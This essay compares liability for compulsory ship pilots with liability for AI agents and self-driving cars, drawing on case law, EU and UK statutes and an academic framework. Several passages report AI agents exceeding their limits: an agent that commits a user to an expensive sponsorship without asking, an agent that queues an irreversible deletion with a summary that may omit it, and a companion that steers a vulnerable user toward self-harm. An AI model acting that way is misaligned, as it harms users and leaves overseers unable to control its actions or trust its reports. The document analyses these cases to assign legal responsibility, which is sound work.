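Many pilots work for a port authority or a company, which has more money than they do. An outsider whose property a ship damages can usually claim from the shipowner, so the pilot's employer matters mainly to the shipowner, who would like the employer to cover that claim or the cost of repairing the ship. Courts in Britain and Australia have repeatedly refused to make the employer pay.

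The tanker Esso Bernicia was berthing at an oil terminal in Shetland on 30 December 1978, with a pilot directing it and three tugs assisting. After a fire, one of the tow lines was cast off, and the tanker hit some mooring dolphins, structures in the water that ships tie up to, and oil escaped. The owner sued the tugs' builder, which blamed the pilot and argued that the harbour authority should answer for him as his employer.

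In 1988 the House of Lords rejected the argument that a harbour authority must answer for a pilot's error. Lord Jauncey reasoned that a pilot navigates as an independent professional, and that the Pilotage Act made him the shipowner's servant for the purposes of navigation, so he could not also be the authority's servant in the same act. Lord Jauncey added that a hospital must answer for its doctors because it has its own duty to treat patients, whereas the harbour authority had a duty to license pilots but no duty to pilot ships.

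The High Court of Australia had reached the same result two years earlier in the Oceanic Crest case, but only by three votes to two. A negligent pilot had damaged port structures at Dampier in Western Australia, and the shipowner wanted the company that employed him to pay. The majority held that the pilot's authority to direct the ship came from his appointment by the state's governor. The company had no authority to pilot ships, so he could not have been exercising such authority on its behalf.

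Justice Deane, dissenting, pointed out that architects and lawyers also work under personal licences and use expertise their employers may lack, yet their employers are liable for their mistakes. Justice Brennan thought the statute made the shipowner liable in addition to the pilot's employer. Because the statute gave the shipowner no control over the pilot, he saw no reason why it should release the employer.

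The dissenters had the stronger argument about agency. As Woggon notes, the majority considered the pilot too independent to be the servant of the employer who hired him, but apparently not too independent to be the servant of the shipowner, who did not hire him. The Privy Council had admitted some of the difficulty in a 1916 Australian case. Lord Loreburn saw "some natural equity" in the view that whoever forces a pilot on a ship should make good the damage, but he still did not make the government pay. The majority's result is easier to defend as a decision about who should bear the cost than as a finding about whose servant the pilot was.

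In Britain, the 1987 Act gave shipowners another argument, because it required harbour authorities to provide pilotage services where they were needed for safety. In 1990 a negligent pilot steered the Cavendish into an obstruction on the way into the Thames, and its owner argued that the Act made the Port of London Authority liable for its pilots' mistakes. Mr Justice Clarke disagreed, saying that Parliament would have used clear terms if it had meant to make so large a change. He also thought the argument led to an absurd result, because after a single mistake by a pilot, a port could claim from the owner for its damaged jetty while the owner claimed from the port for the damaged ship.

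If the Algoma Verity had grounded in the Thames instead of the Delaware, its owner could therefore have recovered none of the $6.6 million from the pilot's employer, and at most £1,000 plus the pilotage charge from the pilot. Some lawyers doubt that the rule protecting employers will last, since ports have taken on more responsibility for safe navigation. After a pilot's error ran the tanker Sea Empress aground off Wales in 1996, the port authority pleaded guilty to a pollution offence. It is odd that a port can be criminally liable for the spill that follows a pilot's mistake but owe the shipowner nothing for the same mistake.

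A port does have to pay for its own failures. In a 1922 case that Manjezi cites, Dundee's harbour authority had announced that pilots would be waiting outside a certain buoy, but they were not there. The court held the authority liable because it had not enforced a proper system. *Limitation of liability*, a section of the Pilotage Act 1983, however, capped what an authority owed at £100 for each pilot it licensed, unless it had been reckless, so an authority with 50 pilots could owe at most £5,000.

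### South Africa closes a gap

Other countries removed the shipowner's defence of compulsory pilotage and then limited the pilot's liability. South Africa limited the pilot's liability first. Its earlier laws excused both the pilot and the port that employed him, but did not make the shipowner liable. According to Woggon, the owner could still use the defence, so a bystander whose property a ship had damaged might have nobody to claim from. Woggon is probably right, but in 1999 Manjezi found no South African authority on the defence.

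The courts limited the exemption by reading it strictly. After two ships collided in Durban harbour in 1997, the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the exemption protected the port if a pilot was ordinarily negligent but not if the pilot was grossly negligent. It defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do.

Under section 76 of South Africa's National Ports Act, in force since November 2006, neither the pilot nor the port authority is liable for anything the pilot does in good faith while performing his functions. The pilot is "deemed to be the servant" of the ship's owner or master, who is liable for what the pilot does. The word "deemed" makes the legal fiction more explicit than the reasoning in the British and Australian cases does. The legislators chose to treat the pilot as the shipowner's employee and did not have to show that he really is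 one.

The new test is also more lenient toward pilots. Woggon argues that even a grossly negligent pilot can be acting in good faith if he honestly believes he is doing the right thing. On his reading, a pilot who foresees the damage and carries on anyway is acting in bad faith, and is liable together with the port authority and the shipowner.

### Why the ship's side pays

In all these systems, the ship's side usually pays the injured party, whoever was directing the ship. If the master rightly let the pilot direct every movement, the master's employer generally owes the same compensation as if the master had been steering. One exception is the Panama Canal, where the canal authority may pay. Shipowners can also often limit their total liability by law.

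The simplest reason for holding the shipowner liable is that the owner can pay. A large ship may be worth well over $100 million, and the owner's liability insurance normally covers the pilot's mistakes as well as the crew's. The injured party also doesn't have to prove which of several people on the bridge gave the wrong order, which may have been impossible to tell from the other ship.

Quick also argues that shipping companies can pay for insurance more easily than pilots, because a voyage earns far more than a pilot's fee. Suppose that one trip in 20,000 ends in a $10 million accident through the pilot's fault. Insuring that risk would cost at least $500 a trip. This would add 10% to a $5,000 pilotage fee, but it is only 0.05% of the $1 million that a voyage might earn.

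The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ship pays the pilot's fee and would end up paying the $500 either way. Quick argues more convincingly that shipowners' premiums would probably fall by less than pilotage fees rose, so ships would pay twice for some of the same cover, though he gives no figures. Pilots may also be unable to buy the insurance at any reasonable price. Australia's government gave pilots' inability to insure themselves as a reason for clarifying their immunity in 2005.

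Another reason to make the owner liable is that the owner's employees are on the bridge. In 1887 the English lawyer R.G. Marsden complained that the defence allowed an owner to let a pilot navigate carelessly when the master could replace him "at any moment". Marsden exaggerated how freely the master could take over, but the master was free to speak up. An owner who must pay for the pilot's mistakes has a good reason to train officers to follow the ship's position and say when something looks wrong.

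### Whether a cap makes pilots careless

Shipowners can object that they pay for the mistakes of pilots whom they did not choose and whose records they may not be allowed to see, while the pilot risks £1,000. After the Sea Empress grounding, an association of tanker owners campaigned to end pilots' immunity, arguing that the prospect of paying damages is a powerful incentive to take care.

Pilots replied that liability would make their work slower and more expensive without improving it. Manjezi considered both positions and sided with the pilots. A pilot could never pay a judgment for millions of dollars, so unlimited liability would ruin him and do little for anyone else. If he bought insurance, the insurer would pay, and most of the incentive the tanker owners wanted would disappear. The threat that matters to a pilot is losing his licence, and with it his living, or going to prison.

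This reply depends on a regulator that is willing to act, as Manjezi concedes. In the Cosco Busan case, the pilot went to prison, but before the accident no qualified Coast Guard physician had reviewed the medical forms that should have lost him his licence. Still, the prospect of a lawsuit would not have got those forms reviewed either. Licensing, unlike a claim for damages, can at least remove a dangerous pilot before he causes an accident.

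The case for capping a pilot's liability is therefore stronger than the case for setting the cap so low. Manjezi himself called the old £100 limit "ludicrously low". A limit of several months' earnings would put some of a pilot's own money at risk in cases too minor for a regulator or prosecutor to pursue, while still leaving the ship's insurer to compensate the injured party.

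## Who pays when an AI agent errs

When a ship damages another vessel in port waters, the injured party can usually claim from the shipowner, whoever was giving the helm orders. No equivalent rule covers AI agents. Someone harmed by an agent must rely on laws about employees, products or negligence, and the claim may be easier or harder depending on whether a person or the agent made the mistake.

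### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under agency law, a company usually has to honour what its sales staff promise. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, its test for agency is that the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent.

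*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) shows that computer scientists' idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. A deployer can consent by switching the system on and instructing it, but a program cannot consent as a person can. The Restatement also requires both parties to be persons, able to hold rights and owe duties, and it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Agency law also treats ships as instruments, although people can sue them by name.

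An error can be harder to claim compensation for if an agent makes it before handing control to a human than if the human makes it afterwards. An employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer was careful. When an instrument does damage, the injured party generally has to show that somebody used it carelessly or that it was defective. If an engineer carelessly deletes customers' records, the customers don't have to find any further fault in the company, but if an agent makes the same mistake, they may have to show that the company chose, configured or supervised it badly.

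Some scholars would remove this difference. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Lior's proposal to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents and to hold the people behind them strictly liable. Anyone who was involved, supervised the agent or could directly control it would count as a principal, so a developer and a deployer could both be liable for the same act.

Parts of agency law are useful even without this change. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. By analogy, if the engineer in the database case released the queue without knowing that it contained a deletion, the release did not ratify the agent's decision to put it there. The test for actual authority fits less well. In Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, that authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. For an AI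 agent, a court would probably have to look at its instructions and permissions instead.

Kolt (2026) finds agency theory more useful for identifying the problems than for solving them. Like human agents, AI agents may have information their principals lack and may not use their discretion loyally. But the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The threat of dismissal, which may restrain an employee, has no obvious effect on software, so the law has to influence the companies behind the agent.

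### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later decisions

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and could not get the reduction.

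In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

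Rivers did not need agency law to reach this result, because he found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An engineer whose job is to check an agent's work might get less sympathy.

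The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the tribunal's decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The decision is weak authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot only gave advice, so the tribunal did not have to decide what happens when control passes between a person and a machine.

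American courts have since considered systems that do more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplies employers with software for screening job applicants. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the court accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Because Workday is a company, it can consent to act for someone else, so this theory avoids the main difficulty with treating software as an agent. It could let injured people hold the developer liable as well as the deployer, although the court has only allowed the claims to proceed.

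In March 2026 another federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The judge found that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case, which then went to an appeals court, is about access, not compensation, but it suggests that a deployer who stays within a user's instructions may still be liable to someone else.

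### The agent as a defective product

A claim for a defective product can succeed without proof that anybody was careless, so it matters less who had control at the time. American courts developed this area of law for physical objects, but Frankfurt Kurnit thinks at least some claims about agents may fit it. The EU has settled the question in its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product even if customers use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

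The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. In June the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found that the 27 countries were at very different stages and that Hungary had already finished.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which under the directive's preamble includes losing concentration while operating machinery. A developer may therefore find it hard to argue that its agent was safe if that safety depended on the overseer reading every request. Under the preamble, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

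The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a case is too technically complex to prove fully, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

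How a user's mistake affects what the developer owes depends on who is claiming compensation. Suppose an agent at a photo-storage company queues the deletion of a family's pictures, and an engineer there carelessly approves it. Because the engineer is a third party to the family's claim, that carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the family for a defective agent. But if a member of the family runs the agent at home and carelessly approves the same deletion, a court may reduce or refuse that person's compensation.

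The customers in the database case would probably get nothing under the directive. The directive compensates only natural persons, so the company cannot claim, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, which normally include a company's customer records. Even the family with the lost photographs might recover little, because compensation for distress depends on national law.

Where the directive applies, neither a contract nor national law may cap what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A British pilot, by contrast, owes at most £1,000 plus the pilotage charges.

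### California's ban on blaming the machine

From 1 January 2026, California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The developer or deployer of an agent might otherwise argue that the agent acted on its own, much as shipowners once escaped liability because a compulsory pilot was directing the ship.

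California barred the autonomy defence before any court had tested it, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The analysis gives the example of a company selling navigation software that it hasn't properly tested for road closures. A car using the software accelerates at a closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by proving the company was negligent, and the company cannot argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause of the injury.

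TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law risked imposing strict liability because defendants could no longer argue foreseeability or user error. The enacted text addresses much of this objection by still allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. AB 316 removes a defense but, unlike Britain's Pilotage Act of 1913, does not make anyone liable.

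AB 316 may give defendants more reason to blame overseers, because they can no longer blame the agent's autonomy. The developer in the database case could not use that defense, but it could point out that the engineer released the queue after 90 seconds. Unless courts ask what the overseer could reasonably have known and done, the law could help turn overseers into the liability sinks that Porter and colleagues describe.

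### Europe's oversight duties

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This last requirement matters for an agent that has queued commands, because stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the commands.

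Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks. These requirements are close to the conditions for an overseer's fault, but Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to give the overseer enough time. "Support" could include time, and an overseer with two urgent jobs at once has a good argument that it should.

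The oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the duties in July 2026. The Product Liability Directive takes effect about a year before the first of them. Once the duties apply, a breach could help a claimant establish a defect.

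Even then, these duties will not apply to many agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, and the high-risk rules cover an agent only if it meets the ordinary definition of a high-risk system. That depends mainly on its intended purpose. An agent for screening job applicants is likely to qualify, while one for moving databases probably does not. Compliance may be difficult for agents that do qualify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

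### Who set the goal and who planned the steps

None of these laws provides a rule for dividing responsibility for an error that built up over several changes of control. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes classifying each harmful step in a task separately, by who set the goal and who planned how to reach it.

Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. Two people act together when both intend the joint activity, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and both know that all of this is true. Yao does not think AI systems meet these conditions. But agents adjust to feedback and divide a goal into steps so convincingly that people treat them as partners and supervise them less. Harm can follow when the person believes they share a plan with the agent, but the agent is doing something else.

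The framework has three categories, one of which has two forms.

| Category | Goal | Steps | Legal model | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Person | Person | Defective product or failure to warn | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, AI follows person | Person | Agent | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the steps |
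| Joint planning, person follows AI | AI | Person | Professional negligence or negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, the person if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | Agent substitutes its own | Agent | An employee's "frolic", with strict product liability | The developer |

An employer does not have to pay for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for private purposes. Yao applies the idea to an AI companion that steers a conversation with a vulnerable user towards self-harm without being told to. Under this approach, the user is no longer responsible for what the system does, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

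To classify a step, a court would use the log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, approvals and commands, to answer four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible or legally significant action, without confirmation?

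In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, but ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so this was joint planning, not drift. But the agent should have asked before committing him, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting it proceed without asking.

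Yao would judge developers by whether they built their agents to describe high-risk actions and get confirmation before taking them, show their sources and uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Someone who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode accepts more of the blame, but only for risks that the choice clearly covered.

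The contractor model is the weakest part of the framework. A human contractor normally pays for his own careless methods, but an agent has no money, so Yao transfers the liability to whoever gave it such wide powers. That may be sensible policy, but it does not follow from the law on contractors. The model also lets deployers argue, much as shipowners once did, that somebody else was choosing the steps. And because Yao often leaves liability with "the developer or deployer", the framework doesn't fully settle who pays the customers in the database case, which is the question that matters most to them. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

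### The two million records, step by step

Applied to the database case, the framework produces a different classification before and after the handover.

| Step | Category | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the records | Joint planning, AI follows person | The goal and the approved plan |
| The agent queues the deletion early | Joint planning, AI follows person | Whether the plan allowed this order |
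| The agent returns control with two lines | Joint planning, person follows AI, if the lines recommended a release | What the summary stated and left out |
| The engineer releases the queue | The same, or pure tool use if the engineer decided alone | What was on the screen during the 90 seconds |

Removing the old copy was part of the job, so queuing the deletion was not drift. It would have been drift if the agent had deleted an unrelated payroll table to pursue an aim of its own.

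The developer could argue that the agent got confirmation for the irreversible step, because nothing happened until the engineer released the queue. But under Yao's standard, the agent must describe the act before asking for confirmation. If the summary mentioned only a mismatch, the engineer did not confirm a deletion by releasing the queue, and much of the liability should fall on the developer. If the summary clearly warned about the deletion, most of the fault would be the engineer's, and the deployer would have to pay as the engineer's employer.

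All this depends on a log that the developer or deployer controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against that party when its records are missing or incomplete. Rivers did something similar in *Moffatt* when Air Canada failed to provide evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the Product Liability Directive lets injured people sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, the essential facts. Unless another law requires longer, a deployer could lawfully delete the log well before the injured person sues.

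### Approving a plan without understanding it

Suppose the agent's plan had 30 steps, with the deletion at step 14 and the final check of the new copy at step 19. The engineer scrolled to the end and approved the plan after ten seconds. The agent then followed it exactly.

Read literally, the log shows that the engineer approved both the goal and the means, so the deployer cannot claim that the agent chose the steps. Yao's test is stricter because it requires the user to have controlled or "knowingly approved" the means. A logged click does not prove that the engineer understood the steps, and the Cosco Busan's signed checklist had the same weakness.

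Suppose an engineer approves an agent's 30-step plan without noticing that step 14 permanently deletes the source tables before a check has been run. A court could ask whether a reasonably competent engineer, given the same display and the same amount of time, would have noticed. Under this test, the engineer could not void the approval just by failing to read the plan, and the developer could not avoid liability just by getting a click on a plan that nobody can follow. If the plan marked step 14 as permanent and showed beside it that the check had not been run, the engineer was careless. If step 14 read "finalise source tables" and looked like the other 29 steps, the developer's design was at fault. The deployer would share the blame if it expected engineers to approve such plans in seconds.

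For this test, the log can provide indirect evidence of the engineer's understanding, such as the wording of each step, how long the plan was open, and whether the engineer asked about anything. A developer could improve the evidence, and probably the decision, by having the engineer state, before approving the plan, what it would permanently delete.

### How contracts move the loss

Even if a court would blame the developer, the deployer may already have agreed to bear the loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. They often exclude liability for lost profits and data, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. The firm gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database, a loss that such terms are likely to exclude.

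Suppose the deployer in the database case pays the developer $2,000 a month, and the loss costs it $600,000. A cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $24,000, or 4% of the loss. If the contract also excludes lost data, the deployer may recover nothing. Like the pilot's cap, this one depends partly on the fee for the service. But a pilot's cap protects an individual who could never pay for a ship, while a developer may be much richer than its customer.

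Developers can shift more of the loss by requiring the deployer to keep a person in the loop. If the engineer was in a meeting, the developer could argue that the deployer broke the contract. Clifford Chance also warns that a deployer may have no contractual right to see the agent's logs, and so may be unable to prove its case. A large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small business buying a standard product usually has to accept the terms offered.

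Frankfurt Kurnit notes that these terms do not bind outsiders. The terms can still affect outsiders, because a deployer that cannot recover its losses from the developer may be unable to compensate its own customers.

| Who suffers the loss | Possible claim | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Against the developer, under their contract | Exclusions and the cap on liability |
| An individual customer | Against the deployer, for carelessness or breach of contract | Proof of fault, or a loss too small to justify a lawsuit |
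| A business customer | Against the deployer, under their contract | The deployer's own exclusions, with no claim under the EU directive |
| A stranger to all the contracts | Against the developer or deployer, for carelessness | Proof of fault, or a purely financial loss |

People with small losses and people whose only possible defendant is insolvent are the most likely to receive nothing. Clearer rules about fault would not help either group much. Even with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer as evidence, Moffatt won $650.88 only about 15 months after first requesting a refund.

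### Insurance that follows the agent

*The China* avoided these problems by letting the injured party claim against a valuable ship without establishing whose servant the pilot was. Suing an AI agent in the same way would achieve little. A court could order a company to hand over its copy of the agent, but the developer could supply another within minutes, and the claimant probably could not sell the copy it received. For a claim against an agent to compensate the injured party as a claim against the ship could, the agent would have to be backed by money.

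A legislature could require insurance for any agent allowed to take irreversible actions affecting other people. The deployer would buy the policy, as a shipowner does, and the agent's logs would carry the policy number. An injured person would only have to show that the insured task caused the loss. The insurer would pay up to a fixed limit, whether the agent or the engineer had control at the time. The handover would still matter to the companies, because the insurer could then use the logs to recover money from whoever was at fault.

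This would not require the law to treat the agent as a person. Yao reports that insurers already sell liability cover for AI, including a small-business policy that HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026. But voluntary insurance protects outsiders only if the deployer buys it and the policy covers the loss.

Insurance could also make deployers less careful. On the earlier figures, cover for a database job costs at least $60. Requiring a second credential for permanent deletions, at $5 a job, would reduce this to $6. If the insurer charges everyone $60, deployers have little financial reason to add the credential. If it charges $6 to deployers who use one, they save $49 a job after paying for it. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with good safeguards, which insurers could check from the logs.

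A compensation fund could cover harm caused by agents whose deployers had no insurance. The Product Liability Directive already allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover from anyone liable. But these funds are for people harmed by defective products, so they would not necessarily help when an agent worked as designed and its overseer made the mistake. To serve the same purpose as the claim against the ship, a fund would have to pay whether the agent was defective or the overseer erred, perhaps using a small charge on every insured agent.

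The hardest risk to insure is one that affects many agents at once. A faulty update could make the same agent delete records at a thousand companies in one afternoon, whereas ships usually run aground one at a time. If each company lost $600,000, the total would be $600 million. An insurer that had priced each job as a separate risk might be unable to pay in full, and the victims would have to share whatever money it had left.

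## Liability that moves with control: automated vehicles

Compulsory insurance would compensate the victim of an AI agent's error whoever had control at the time, much as a shipowner pays for a pilot's mistake. The opposite approach is to shift responsibility to whoever has control. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies a version of this to self-driving cars in Britain. The responsibility that shifts is mainly criminal and covers how the car drives, including speeding and careless driving. Compensation falls under separate rules, which make an insurer pay first.

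### Authorisation and the user-in-charge

Responsibility can move only if the government has authorised the car. To qualify, the car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road, ready to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only while somebody watches it does not qualify, so its driver stays responsible throughout.

The authorisation must specify how each self-driving feature switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it works. One driver Perry and Ammari interviewed had worked out for himself that his car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Under the Act, the user of an authorised car should not have to discover its limits this way.

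Each authorised car also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the required standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the entity is not prosecuted in the driver's place. The entity must have enough money to pay any penalties.

Some features will need a person in the car. While such a feature is on, anyone who is in a position to take control but is not controlling the car is the "user-in-charge". According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user-in-charge must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but does not have to watch the road. They may not use a mobile phone, but they may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when the car needs them to drive.

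Under UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on offences, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. They can still commit other offences, such as leaving the car parked illegally or not paying a toll. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. Switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state is a separate offence. A person who moves to the back seat keeps a driver's legal duties until somebody else takes over or the feature is off.

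### The transition demand

When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a transition demand, a signal to take control by the end of a set time, the transition period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for them to prepare and take control;
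- the car keeps driving safely and legally during the period;
- the car gives another signal when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with the situation if nobody has taken over by then.

The person's responsibility depends on how far this process has gone.

| Moment | Who is driving | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is off | The person | Their driving |
| The feature is on | The car | Not the car's driving |
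| During the transition period | The car, unless the person takes over early | Not the car's driving |
| After the period, if nobody has taken over | The car | The car's driving, unless the car fails to deal safely with the missed takeover |
| After the person has taken over | The person | Their driving, but not harm that results only from what the car did earlier |

A person who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that the transition period had not ended. If they instead claim that the car dealt badly with the missed takeover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The lighter burden makes sense because a driver is badly placed to prove how software behaved. But even proving who was in charge and whether the transition period had ended may depend on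 the car's records.

Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla hit a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In such a case, the statement "Autopilot was on" could be true but misleading about who was controlling the speed. In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended that self-driving cars record at least when and where the self-driving feature switches on or off, the car issues a transition demand, or the car detects a collision.

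### A law without any cars yet

Most of this system does not operate yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and its consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the government expected the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

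The draft principles also leave out the handover. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says the principles cover only whether a car can drive itself, and that other rules will deal with returning control to a person. The length of the transition period, which determines when responsibility moves, is therefore still undecided.

The Act's permit scheme for automated passenger services is further along, and companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). London's first such service began without a permit. Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers on 3 September under the ordinary licensing rules for minicabs. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process at the time. The minicab rules require a licensed driver who stays legally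 responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

### Germany: the keeper pays throughout

German law lets victims recover compensation regardless of who was driving. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate people whom its operation injures, without any proof of fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. The keeper remains liable when an automated system takes over. In 2017 Germany raised the cap on the keeper's liability for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million in cases where the use of such a system causes the harm.

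The driver's own liability does depend on what the driver did, though German law presumes the driver was at fault unless they prove otherwise. Anyone who switches on an automated system for its intended use still counts as the driver, even though they may turn their attention away from the road. They must take control without delay when the system signals them to, or when it should be obvious to them that the system can no longer handle the conditions. Under the British Act, by contrast, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity until the transition period after a demand to take control has ended. The German rule gives drivers a reason to react to smoke or a burst tyre without waiting for a signal, but leaves them less sure how much attention they must still pay.

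A keeper can make the same complaint as a shipowner with a compulsory pilot, since the keeper did not write the software and cannot inspect it. The answer is also similar, in that the keeper has to insure the car and the insurer can try to recover what it pays out from the manufacturer if the product was defective.

Britain's rules on compensation are closer to this than its rules on offences are. Under a 2018 law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and can then claim from whoever was at fault. If a person was driving, the victims claim against that person, whose insurer normally pays. When control passed may matter most to the person in the driving seat, because the insurer may have to pay for that person's injuries if the car was driving itself, whereas compulsory motor insurance does not normally cover drivers who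 injure themselves.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot required the driver to keep watching the road, so in law McGee had never handed over the driving. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, and that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But in August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200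 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The first two sums are Tesla's share of total losses of about $129 million.

A rule based only on control would have put all of the blame on McGee. The jury could divide it between him and Tesla because the claim also concerned how Tesla had designed the system and what it had told drivers. A driver with a duty to watch the road and a company that made it easier to stop watching can both be at fault. McGee still received two-thirds of the blame, so the verdict did not excuse him for looking for his phone, but it also did not make him a moral crumple zone for Tesla's mistakes.

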